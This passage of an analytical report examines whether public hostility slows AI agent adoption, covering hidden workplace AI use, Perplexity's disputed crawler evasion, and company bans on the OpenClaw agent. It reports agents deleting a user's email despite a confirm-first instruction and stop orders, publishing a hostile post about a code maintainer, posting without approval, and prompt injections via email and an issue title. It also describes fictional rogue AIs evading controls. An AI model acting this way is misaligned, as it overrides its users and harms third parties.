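The model fits a rogue outbreak only loosely. It has no near misses, so the estimated danger keeps falling until the disaster strikes. An outbreak that did limited damage would presumably raise μ, and the condition would then favour waiting longer. The model also counts quiet years as evidence of safety, which makes sense for a disaster that everyone would notice. It makes less sense for gradual disempowerment, because output could grow and crime could fall for forty years while people lost influence.

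### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how important this assumption is. If some harms appear only when people use AI in the real world, refusing to use it also prevents society from discovering those harms.

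For example, suppose a year of widespread AI use brings a benefit of 1 but also does damage of 3 if the technology is harmful, and the chance of that is 40%. On average, the first year loses 0.2, but people learn from it whether the technology is harmful. If it is, they stop using it. If not, the second year brings another benefit of 1, and the 60% chance of that is worth 0.6. The experiment is therefore worthwhile, even though the first year alone is expected to do more harm than good.

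If people couldn't stop using the technology, they would also suffer the damage in the second year whenever it turned out to be harmful, so the same experiment would lose 0.4 on average. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, someone optimistic about AI should hold back, while someone moderately pessimistic may still want to use it a little to learn about it.

The case for delay is strongest where the use of AI agents is hard to undo. This fits the dangers Kulveit and Stix describe fairly well, but it isn't true of every agent. A shop can remove a shopping agent in an afternoon and may learn something useful from its mistakes, so hostility that stops such trials loses information and protects little. Keeping agents away from power grids while letting people experiment with them in shops would give most of the benefit of both delay and experimentation.

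### Competitors who don't wait

If only one company refuses to use AI agents, it may lose business to companies that use them. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about countries: if some give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies could end up in the countries where people have the least influence. Economic growth also pays for armies, so a cautious country might eventually have to follow the others.

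A company that limits delegation on principle bears the lost business alone, but widespread public hostility affects its competitors too. If customers won't deal with an automated bank, giving an agent more authority may lose the bank money. Hostility could therefore reduce the competitive pressure against restraint.

Hostility slows delegation most where customers can see that a company uses AI and can go elsewhere. It does little to stop a company from using an agent to choose suppliers in a back office, and less to slow a foreign rival whose customers don't fear AI. Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI will need international coordination to work. Fear might help bring about an agreement, but a company losing orders today can't wait for one.

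### If adoption is slow anyway

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that even if AI advances quickly, it will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around electric power.

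They think adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They found about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases. Outside dangerous work, a survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now over two years old and can't show how quickly companies have adopted agents since.

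If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, hostility would add little to existing delays. But some of those delays exist because people refuse to use AI. Hospitals and regulators are slow because they insist on evidence of safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to keep insisting on it as new dangerous uses appear. Adoption might be much faster if people became less cautious. A scare could help maintain this caution when companies would otherwise be tempted to relax it.

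Slow change is also compatible with gradual disempowerment. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Electricity took decades to spread, but factories still needed workers afterwards. Human influence depends on whether companies will still need people after the transformation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect they will, because a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI. Kulveit's group expects AI labour to become too fast and complex for people to oversee.

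In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use, not when laboratories develop it, and that this gives society many chances to intervene. The argument for slowing delegation relies on the same idea. But Narayanan and Kapoor think keeping AI under control isn't especially hard, so they see less need to hold it back. In slides published by the World Bank under the same title as the essay, Narayanan recommends making society more resilient and promoting adoption, which is close to the opposite of slowing delegation.

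### Whether institutions were serving people to begin with

Another objection is that institutions had stopped serving most people well long before AI agents arrived. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions and found that a majority generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If human participation protects people so poorly, preserving it may not achieve much. Weak institutions may also waste the time a delay gives them.

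Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and say in a footnote that this doesn't mean institutions are just or satisfy everyone. That is enough for their argument, because a government that often ignores the majority still has to feed its workers and pay its soldiers, and could treat people much worse if it needed neither. The objection does more to weaken the hope that institutions will use a delay well. Someone who accepts it might still want to slow delegation, but would have to put more effort into reforming institutions and expect less from waiting.

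### An imagined backlash

The Rogue Replication Timeline, a 2025 offshoot of *AI 2027*, describes how such a backlash might go. It is fiction with invented numbers, and is useful mainly for the difficulties it raises. In the story, about 100,000 copies of rogue AI systems are running by November 2026. Most try to earn money, often for the people who released them, and many break the law to do it.

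In this scenario, fraud and hacking have made the public furious by early 2027, and some protests draw more than 50,000 people. Many governments make it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI, and companies that rent out computing power must thoroughly check their customers' identities. Yet the leading AI company's approval rating is only four points lower than at the same stage of the original scenario, and the company releases a more powerful model in April to keep up with its competitors.

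Some countries decline to pass restrictions and welcome the extra labour. Computing firms oppose the identity checks because rogue AIs are good customers. When one firm notices an advanced AI system renting its machines, somebody there copies the model and sells access to it on criminal marketplaces. Reporting the model would probably have led the authorities to confiscate it without compensation. Rogue systems get past the new checks by hacking, using stolen identities, or paying and tricking people into helping them. By April there are about a million rogue systems.

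## 2025: how AI use was hidden where it was unwelcome

In the Rogue Replication Timeline, AI systems get around the new restrictions themselves. In 2025, people were already getting around restrictions on AI at work, usually for ordinary reasons such as finishing a report sooner. Employees used chatbots without telling their managers, academics ignored rules they had agreed to, and an AI company was accused of disguising its software to reach websites that had blocked it.

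If the displacement argument is right, we should expect this kind of behaviour. Most of the evidence concerns chatbots, though, so we can learn more from it about people's willingness to hide AI than about the damage a hidden agent could do.

### When hiding pays

Suppose an analyst saves five hours a week by having a chatbot draft her reports, and her employer disapproves of AI. She can stop using the chatbot and lose the five hours. She can admit to using it and lose standing with her boss, which she values at eight hours a week. Or she can hide her use. If getting caught would be as bad for her as losing 40 hours, and she has a 5% chance of being caught in any week, her expected loss from hiding it is two hours a week. She hides it because that still leaves her three hours a week better off than stopping.

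More generally, hiding is the best choice when

p × k < g and p × k < c

where p is the chance of getting caught, k is the cost of getting caught, g is the gain from using AI and c is the cost of using it openly.

Hostility raises c. Someone who used AI openly before a scare now has a reason not to, but whether they stop using it or hide it depends on the other three numbers. If the employer also starts checking, and the analyst's chance of getting caught rises to 20%, she would lose eight hours a week by hiding her use and would do better to give up the chatbot. So the same hostility can reduce AI use in a firm that can detect it but drive it into hiding in a firm that can't.

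People don't calculate like this, and some will obey a rule just because it is a rule. But the evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives a rough idea of each number.

### Workers who kept quiet

The most widely quoted figure comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG. Only employees, more than 32,000 of them according to Melbourne Business School, answered the questions about work, and 57% of them admitted to hiding their use of AI or passing off its output as their own.

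The question began "At your work, how often have you…" and listed various behaviours. The 57% combines two of them, "Avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and "Presented AI-generated content as your own". The answers ranged from "never" to "very often", and the survey's headline figures count everyone who didn't answer "never". Someone who once pasted a chatbot's paragraph into an email is therefore in the same group as someone who secretly uses a banned tool every day. The question also didn't cover whom the employee was hiding it from or whether any rule forbade it.

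The survey did ask separately about employers' policies. Only 6% of employees said their organisation had banned generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Breaches of company rules, such as uploading confidential information to a public chatbot, were most common among this group:

| Employer's policy on generative AI | Share who had broken rules |
|---|---|
| Banned | 67% |
| Allowed, with guidance | 56% |
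| Employee unsure | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

In HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?*, Nicole Gillespie, one of the researchers, said, "If employers prohibit Gen AI, people hide what they're doing." She added that people who have seen the benefits are tempted to keep using AI even when it breaks the rules.

She may be right, but a survey that questions each person once can't show it. Part of the gap exists by definition, because any use of generative AI breaks a ban, while employees without a policy have fewer rules to break. The cause could also run the other way, if some employers banned AI after discovering that staff had uploaded company secrets.

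Another problem is that the rule-breaking figures cover only employees who use AI, so they leave out anyone who stopped because of a ban. For example, two firms might each have 100 staff. In the firm without a ban, 60 people use AI and 20 of them (33%) break a rule. In the other, a ban persuades most users to stop, leaving 12, of whom eight (67%) break a rule. These percentages match the survey's, but in this example the ban has cut AI use by 80% and the number of rule-breakers by 60%. To find out what bans do, researchers would have to follow the same staff before and after a ban, or count everyone who stopped.

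The survey offers better evidence that falling trust need not reduce use. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed in 2022, employees used AI more by 2024 but trusted it less. Trust in AI at work fell meaningfully in ten of these countries, and in Brazil it dropped from 77% to 56%. The researchers think people lowered their expectations after seeing the tools make mistakes. Such disappointment with a useful product is milder than fear after a rogue outbreak, but the finding means the first step of the brake argument can happen without the others.

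The benefits of using AI help explain this. Two-thirds of employees in organisations that used AI said it had made work more efficient, and about two in five said they sometimes or often felt unable to finish their work without it. Nearly half worried about falling behind if they didn't use it.

### Why they hid it

Employers' bans led some workers to use AI in secret well before 2025. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said he had met many people who used AI on their own phones because their companies had banned it, according to Fortune (2023). He admitted that data were hard to find.

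Two years later, the software company Ivanti found that 42% of office workers used tools like ChatGPT at work and that one in three of those kept it secret. Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* (2025) listed unclear guidelines, bans on favourite tools and fear of judgement among the causes. But Fortune (2025) reported that the most common reason in the Ivanti survey, at 36%, was wanting a "secret advantage" over colleagues. Another 30% feared losing their jobs.

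Hostility explains only some of the hidden use. An employee who wants an edge over colleagues would hide their AI use even in a company that welcomes it, and one who fears that AI could replace them has most to fear from a boss who is enthusiastic about it. The displacement argument therefore applies only to the hidden use that hostility adds.

Surveys from 2026 differ on how common hiding AI use has become. In June, a survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for managing technical operations, found that 66% of office workers had used AI tools their employer didn't allow, as Lee reported for the news site DigitalToday. The share was 72% in companies with at least 1,500 employees. A third of those who used AI for work said they would deliberately not tell a manager. About 30% blamed overly restrictive rules or the likely reaction of colleagues, and 29% blamed unclear rules. *Workers feel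 using AI is 'cheating', hide AI use from employers* (McNamara, 2026) reports that one in three employees in Australia used AI without their employer's knowledge, and more than 40% said that using it felt like cheating.

Yet Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that roughly three in four American office workers were open about their AI use with managers and colleagues in spring 2026. Atlassian and PagerDuty both sell software to workplaces, so neither survey is neutral. They also asked different questions. Someone who talks freely about using the company's approved chatbot but hides using a banned one would count as open in one survey and secretive in the other. The two surveys therefore don't show whether hiding is becoming more common.

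In PagerDuty's survey, more than half of the AI policy breaches that employers discovered ended with informal guidance, and 48% of the people involved received formal discipline, so some evidently received both. An employee who expects only informal guidance has little reason to stop. That could change if a rogue AI outbreak led employers to treat unauthorised AI as a security threat and dismiss people for using it.

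Most of these workers were hiding that a chatbot had drafted their text. Using a chatbot can leak confidential information, as when PagerDuty's respondents put customer records into public tools, but the chatbot can't operate the company's systems. Hidden agents can, which is why employers were alarmed when staff ran the OpenClaw agent on company machines in early 2026.

### What honesty costs

Employees who say that colleagues will think less of them for using AI appear to be right. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people in total, and in every experiment participants had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. The experiments tested trust in professors, job applicants, designers and investment funds, among others.

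*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Schilke and Reimann tried gentler wording, such as that the AI had only proofread the text or that a human had checked its output, but trust still fell, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate lost less trust, but they still lost some.

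Schilke and Reimann explain this through legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. Observers expect a professor to read the essays and may feel cheated if software read them instead, even if the grades are fair.

Trust fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector, and fell less when people disclosed it themselves. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, someone who cares only about trust does better on average by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. For a few paragraphs in a report, the chance of exposure is probably far lower than that.

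The experiments measured how observers react, not whether AI users then hide their use. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann argued that the loss of trust can encourage concealment and punish those who follow disclosure rules, a reasonable inference from their results but one they had not tested. In an article published by the University of Arizona, they also said it was unclear whether the loss of trust would fade as AI became more common.

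Atlassian's experiment suggests that the penalty for disclosing AI use had not faded by spring 2026. The company showed 961 American office workers the same email, supposedly from a colleague, with or without a note that AI had helped. Those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project. In workplaces that celebrated AI, however, the tendency to see its users as lazy was almost absent. Atlassian didn't assign people to workplaces at random, so other differences between the firms could explain this. Still, the result fits the idea that c depends on an organisation's attitude to AI. Hostility after an outbreak would presumably make more workplaces suspicious of it.

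Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested what workers do when they can't hide their AI use, which the evidence above doesn't show. The study hired 450 American freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The freelancers knew that an evaluator would review their results and help decide who was offered more work at double the pay. The evaluator would see how accurate each freelancer was and, for some of them, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

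Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on it was private, and in 26.2% when the evaluator could see it. Their accuracy also fell, from 79.1% to 76.4%, because they followed the AI less often without getting better at choosing when to follow it. They held back even though Almog had told them that the evaluator would judge only their likely accuracy. Their caution had some basis, because when Almog later let returning workers rate each other, they marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

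So visibility does reduce AI use, though fairly weakly, in a job where using AI was allowed and expected. The freelancers who knew that nobody would see how much they relied on AI used it more and did better work, which suggests why people value secrecy.

### Rules that academics agreed to and broke

Academic publishing offers better evidence of the effects of rules than the workplace surveys do, because researchers can examine what people wrote instead of asking them.

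He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI. They estimated how much AI-written text appeared each month from word patterns typical of language models, and found that it grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 that they searched in full, only 76 disclosed using AI for writing. In early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. The Scientist's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* reports a similar result from more than a million full papers.

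These policies were hardly hostile, though. All but 29 of the 3,585 journals with a policy required authors to disclose AI use, and only 27 banned it, so the study provides almost no evidence about bans. It shows that a disclosure rule achieves little when nobody checks. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, which is about what one would expect if the policies had no effect and those journals published a proportionate share of the papers.

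The American Association for Cancer Research banned peer reviewers for its ten journals from using generative AI. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran the reviews through a detector. After the ban took effect in late 2023, the number of reviews flagged for AI text fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter. It then began to rise again, and in 2024 the detector flagged almost 5% of reviews.

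The ban seems to have slowed AI use for only a few months. But a drop of 12 reviews could be chance, and there was no comparison group of journals without a ban, where AI use might have risen faster. Authors, who were allowed to use AI if they declared it, used it far more than reviewers did. The detector flagged 23% of their abstracts in 2024, while fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed any AI use, according to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025).

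The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning went further and checked whether reviewers were secretly using AI. They imposed a complete ban on AI only on reviewers who had chosen it or said they would be happy either way. Then they hid text in the papers that would lead a language model to include certain phrases in any review it wrote. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 506 people who had written 795 reviews with AI after agreeing not to. The conference deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by the offenders.

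Nobody had forced this rule on the reviewers, so resentment of it can't have been their main reason for breaking it. Convenience seems more likely, since reviewing a paper takes hours. The risk of having their own papers rejected, a severe penalty for a researcher, evidently didn't deter these reviewers, who seem to have thought nobody was looking. The organisers say the trap would catch only the most careless, so more reviewers probably broke the rule than were caught.

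The episode also mildly supports the argument that hostility to AI slows delegation. The conference found and removed hidden AI use, and next year's reviewers will know that the organisers check. But they will also know what kind of trap to look for. Companies that want to catch hidden AI use will have to keep changing their methods for the same reason.

### Perplexity and the websites that refused it

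Websites can refuse AI too, but some visitors have a commercial reason to get in anyway. Many sites publish a file listing the pages that automated visitors should avoid. The file is only a request, so some sites also use software to block these visitors.

In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and sells this kind of blocking, accused the AI search company Perplexity of evading both. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test in which Cloudflare bought new web addresses that no search engine had listed, put pages on them and barred all automated visitors. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about the pages, it gave detailed information from them.

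Cloudflare said that Perplexity's crawler, the software that fetches pages, identified itself at first. When a site blocked it, Cloudflare said, another crawler visited, disguised as a person's ordinary web browser and using addresses Perplexity hadn't declared. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from the declared crawler and 3 to 6 million from the undeclared one. In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT stopped fetching pages when the site disallowed it, and Cloudflare saw no disguised crawler afterward.

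Perplexity denied the accusation in a blog post, saying that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it millions of requests from BrowserBase, an outside service that runs web browsers for many customers. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is different from crawling the web to build a database, and that an assistant acting for a person should have the same access as that person. That argument concerns what websites should allow, and would not justify a disguise if there was one. Cloudflare sells protection against the behaviour it reported, but a general dislike of AI companies would not easily explain its comparison with ChatGPT.

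If Cloudflare was right, the block had mixed results. Hidden traffic replaced some of the open traffic, as expected under the displacement argument. But Cloudflare could recognise the hidden crawler and began to block that too. Perplexity then answered less precisely, using other websites. Better detection brought the block closer to slowing AI use rather than just hiding it.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerned Comet, a web browser whose assistant can find a product on Amazon and buy it for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity refused to give the assistant a label that would let Amazon recognise and block it. The use was hidden in the sense that Amazon, unlike the shopper, could not easily tell that an agent was at work.

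After trying technical blocks and a warning letter, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts. The judge found that Comet had entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The appeals court put the order on hold while it considered the case, according to Retail Insight Network.

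On 4 August 2026 the appeals court overturned the order. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The browser runs on the user's own computer. The assistant sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user was the one visiting Amazon, with the assistant's help. It also worried that Amazon's reading of a criminal law could make ordinary shoppers liable. Civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject that reading, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes.

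The court stressed that it was deciding only what counts as access under the hacking laws. Amazon could still try other claims, such as breach of contract, and can still block the assistant if it can detect it. But a shop that wants to refuse agents can no longer count on this law to enforce the refusal.

The ruling may also affect how companies build agents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents visit. An agent that works through the customer's browser is legally safer for its developer but harder for the website to distinguish from the customer. Developers that expect shops to turn away labelled agents also have good reason not to label them.

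### A person who signs for the machine

A company can also hide how much it delegates without hiding that it uses AI. It can put a person in charge of a decision on paper while the software still makes the decision.

Demand for human involvement is strong. When Gillespie and colleagues asked employees how people and AI should share managerial decisions such as hiring and pay, nearly half chose a split of 75% human and 25% AI. Only about one in ten wanted AI to have the larger share. An employer could respond by giving managers more say or by having a manager sign off whatever the software recommends, and the two would look much the same from outside.

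Governments often accept a person's signature as oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, a limit that an agency can avoid by giving an official a token role. Others require that the official be free to overrule the algorithm or have "meaningful" input. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. They tend to defer to the algorithm when it is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse.

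He concludes that such rules give false reassurance. They make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because officials can point to the human safeguard, and they let the agency and the software's supplier avoid responsibility when the algorithm fails.

The person who signed may then be held responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the nearest human protects the technology by taking the blame for something they barely controlled. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots made serious mistakes and received much of the blame. But years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and the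 system returned control to them at a particularly bad moment.

A lender's software might decide 400 loan applications a day. If customers demanded after a rogue outbreak that a human decide, the lender could hire a loan officer to approve every case. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she would have 72 seconds for each, too little time to check an applicant's income, so she would approve what the software recommended. A letter with her name on it would satisfy the customer, but the software would be making the same decisions as before. If it wrongly refused someone, the lender could say that its loan officer had made a mistake.

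The lender has delegated the decision just as fully as before. Payroll records would show one more person working in lending, which makes the loss of human influence harder to notice. The officer gives the lender some protection against loss of control, since she could refuse to sign if the software did something bizarre, but she is unlikely to catch a subtler fault.

A signature doesn't always reassure people. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell even when the disclosure said that a human had reviewed the AI's work. The lender may therefore do best to put the officer's name on the letter and not tell customers about the software.

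Regulators could check how often the loan officer overrules the software instead of relying on her signature. But when others could see how much Almog's freelancers relied on AI, the freelancers relied on it less without getting better at spotting its errors. An officer who needs to look independent might similarly overturn a few recommendations at random. A better test would be to add known mistakes to her queue and count how many she catches. Green similarly proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before it uses an algorithm. Evidence that oversight works would matter even more for agents with access to bank accounts, because a customer may approve a payment with one tap and the money is gone before anyone looks again.

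## Early 2026: company bans on the OpenClaw agent

By early 2026 some employees were installing OpenClaw, an agent that could send their emails as well as draft them, and several employers banned it by name. These bans were the first sizeable test of firms refusing agents, but hardly anyone measured the results.

### An agent with the run of a computer

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, who released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and then renamed it twice. It runs on the user's own computer and uses a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, to decide what to do. Users send it instructions through chat apps like WhatsApp or Slack. It can answer their email, manage their calendar, open their files and run programs. Krebs on Security (2026) explains that it is also designed to act without waiting for a request.

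The agent is both most useful and most dangerous when it has access to everything. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of seeing private data, reading material from strangers and being able to send messages out the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can trick an agent with all three abilities into handing over the data. Sophos, a security company, gives the example of an email asking the agent to reply with the contents of its owner's password manager. Some owners also left the agent's control panel open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security, found hundreds of these panels, through which a stranger could read months of private messages and copy the agent's login credentials.

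### Deleted email, a hostile blog post and bad advice

In February an OpenClaw agent offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the code. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

Later that month Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her email in bulk anyway. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it "like I was defusing a bomb". Her instruction seems to have been only a request to the model, with nothing in the software to block a deletion she hadn't approved.

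The third incident, in March, involved a similar in-house agent at Meta, not OpenClaw itself. An engineer asked the agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and it posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported. The colleague followed the advice, which was wrong. For more than two hours, engineers without permission could see large amounts of company and user data, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said nobody had mishandled user data.

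None of these incidents was a rogue outbreak on the scale imagined in the brake argument, but some people treated them as signs of a general danger. In *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), the AI researcher David Krueger grouped the first two with a report of a Chinese agent secretly mining cryptocurrency, and called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development. He described them as three incidents in three weeks, although the attack on Shambaugh came more than six weeks before his article.

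Krueger distrusted AI agents in general, as the first step of the brake argument requires. The employers' bans were narrower, and the earliest came before any of these incidents. Those employers worried mainly that OpenClaw was insecure, so their bans are weak evidence of how firms would react to agents that had gone rogue.

### What the bans covered

Jason Grad, who runs the technology company Massive, told his 20 employees in January to keep OpenClaw off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. A Meta executive told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. His order covered only his team, so it doesn't show that Meta had a company-wide ban.

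By 8 February three South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, had also restricted OpenClaw. Financial News (2026) reported that Kakao's notice covered its internal network and work devices. These were the first bans on a particular AI tool that Korean companies had formally announced since the restrictions on the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier.

A ban on work devices does not cover an employee who installs OpenClaw at home and connects it to the company's Slack. Massive's rule did, because it included accounts as well as machines. An agent connected this way could read internal documents and send summaries to the employee's WhatsApp, and the employer's monitoring software would not detect it. Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* adds that personal devices often store logins for work systems, which an attacker could steal through the agent.

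The bans seem to have become common. Lin (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a September post on OpenClaw's own blog, that IT departments in most organisations banned such agents by default and that the use of persistent agents, which keep running in the background, was still limited. Lin had a reason to stress this problem, since the post announced a version meant to solve it, but a project has little to gain by exaggerating how few organisations use its product. The Slovenian technology magazine Monitor similarly described IT departments banning OpenClaw en masse in *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka* (2026).

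Many people in China welcomed OpenClaw. In March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it on their laptops, according to Fortune (2026). In a Bloomberg interview reported by Claw Times, Steinberger said that Chinese companies were pressing their staff to find ways to become ten times more efficient, while American companies restricted agents. Chinese regulators did limit OpenClaw's use in government agencies and state-owned companies. A Western firm worried about falling behind could point to the Shenzhen queue as grounds for that worry, although many of the people in it were students and retirees.

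### Who stopped and who carried on

Nobody appears to have published a count of OpenClaw installations in the same firms before and after a ban. Such a count was possible, because by 3 February security staff could download scripts that detect the program on company machines (Ullrich 2026, *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)*). The available figures come mostly from companies that sell protection against unauthorised AI, and they don't show whether installations fell after a ban.

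The most widely repeated figure comes from *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* (Balilti, 2026), in which the security company Token Security reported that employees were using the agent at 22% of its customers. This is a share of firms, so a firm where one employee uses the agent counts the same as one where everyone does. Token's customers may also differ from other firms, and the report ends by advertising Token's product for finding such agents.

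A bigger problem is that the finding predates most of the known bans. Tarre (2026), in *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks*, covered it on 29 January. It therefore shows how quickly staff took up the agent when few employers had a rule about it, but can't show that they defied a ban. American Banker's *OpenClaw AI creates shadow IT risks for banks* repeated the figure from another security firm's February report, where it had become "up to 22%".

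Bitdefender, which also sells security software, found in February that employees had installed hundreds of agents on company machines. Some OpenClaw installations weren't the user's choice. An attacker hid an instruction in the title of a problem report sent to the makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant. An AI system that sorted the reports followed it, which helped the attacker get a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update then installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers. A ban on staff use doesn't prevent such installations, and a simple count of installations would wrongly treat the victims as hidden users.

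Without better data, the risks and benefits of hiding OpenClaw use are the best guide to what staff did. On a company laptop, the IT department can search for the program's files, and at Meta an employee caught with it could lose their job. Most people would probably stop. Sophos thinks that most companies can feasibly block the agent. On a private laptop the chance of getting caught is much lower, although connecting the agent to a work account can leave a record that an administrator could find. OpenClaw also acts under its user's identity, much as Perplexity's shopping assistant did on Amazon, so colleagues may not recognise its work. Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation*, a page on a site that tracks AI agents, warns that this lack of visible traces is not evidence of low use.

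Worldwide downloads didn't collapse after the first bans. The Information reported that people downloaded OpenClaw more than 400,000 times on one day that spring, close to the record of 500,000. Weekly downloads later fell as low as 835,000 and then rose to a peak of 4.7 million, according to Summify's *Peter Steinberger*, an automated summary of a talk by the founder. These totals include hobbyists and repeat downloads, so they are weak evidence about use in offices.

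The temporary fall also had causes unrelated to employers. *OpenClaw Rise and Fall*, a blog post, attributes it to unreliable performance and the loss of cheap access to AI models. *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief* reports that on 4 April Anthropic stopped letting customers run OpenClaw on an ordinary Claude subscription, so they had to pay for each use. If the blog post is right, a price rise put off more users than fear did.

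Firms might have been slow to adopt OpenClaw even without bans. In February, a security executive said in Goldman's *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026) that large companies would adopt such an insecure system much more slowly than individuals. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, was glad that hobbyists were trying it first, because companies could learn from their mistakes. His view is close to Gans's case for small, reversible experiments, although Shambaugh had not agreed to take part in one.

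### Separate machines and approved agents

Many firms that refused OpenClaw still wanted what it could do. Massive barred it from its own systems and then sold a service for it. Digital Today reported that Kakao later connected OpenClaw to its developer platform, so that users' agents could work with Kakao's calendar, map and gift services. These decisions were consistent with the bans, because an agent on a customer's computer endangers the customer's data rather than the company's. But both companies were helping outsiders delegate more while keeping the agent away from their own staff.

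Other companies offered replacements for OpenClaw or ways to secure it. In March the chipmaker Nvidia introduced NemoClaw, a set of services meant to make OpenClaw more secure, and Perplexity promoted its own agent as a safer alternative, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*. The Information reported that the start-up Genspark gave each customer's agent a virtual computer in the cloud, so that malware would do its damage there. Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs in a virtual machine, a sealed-off section of the user's computer, and by default asks before editing files.

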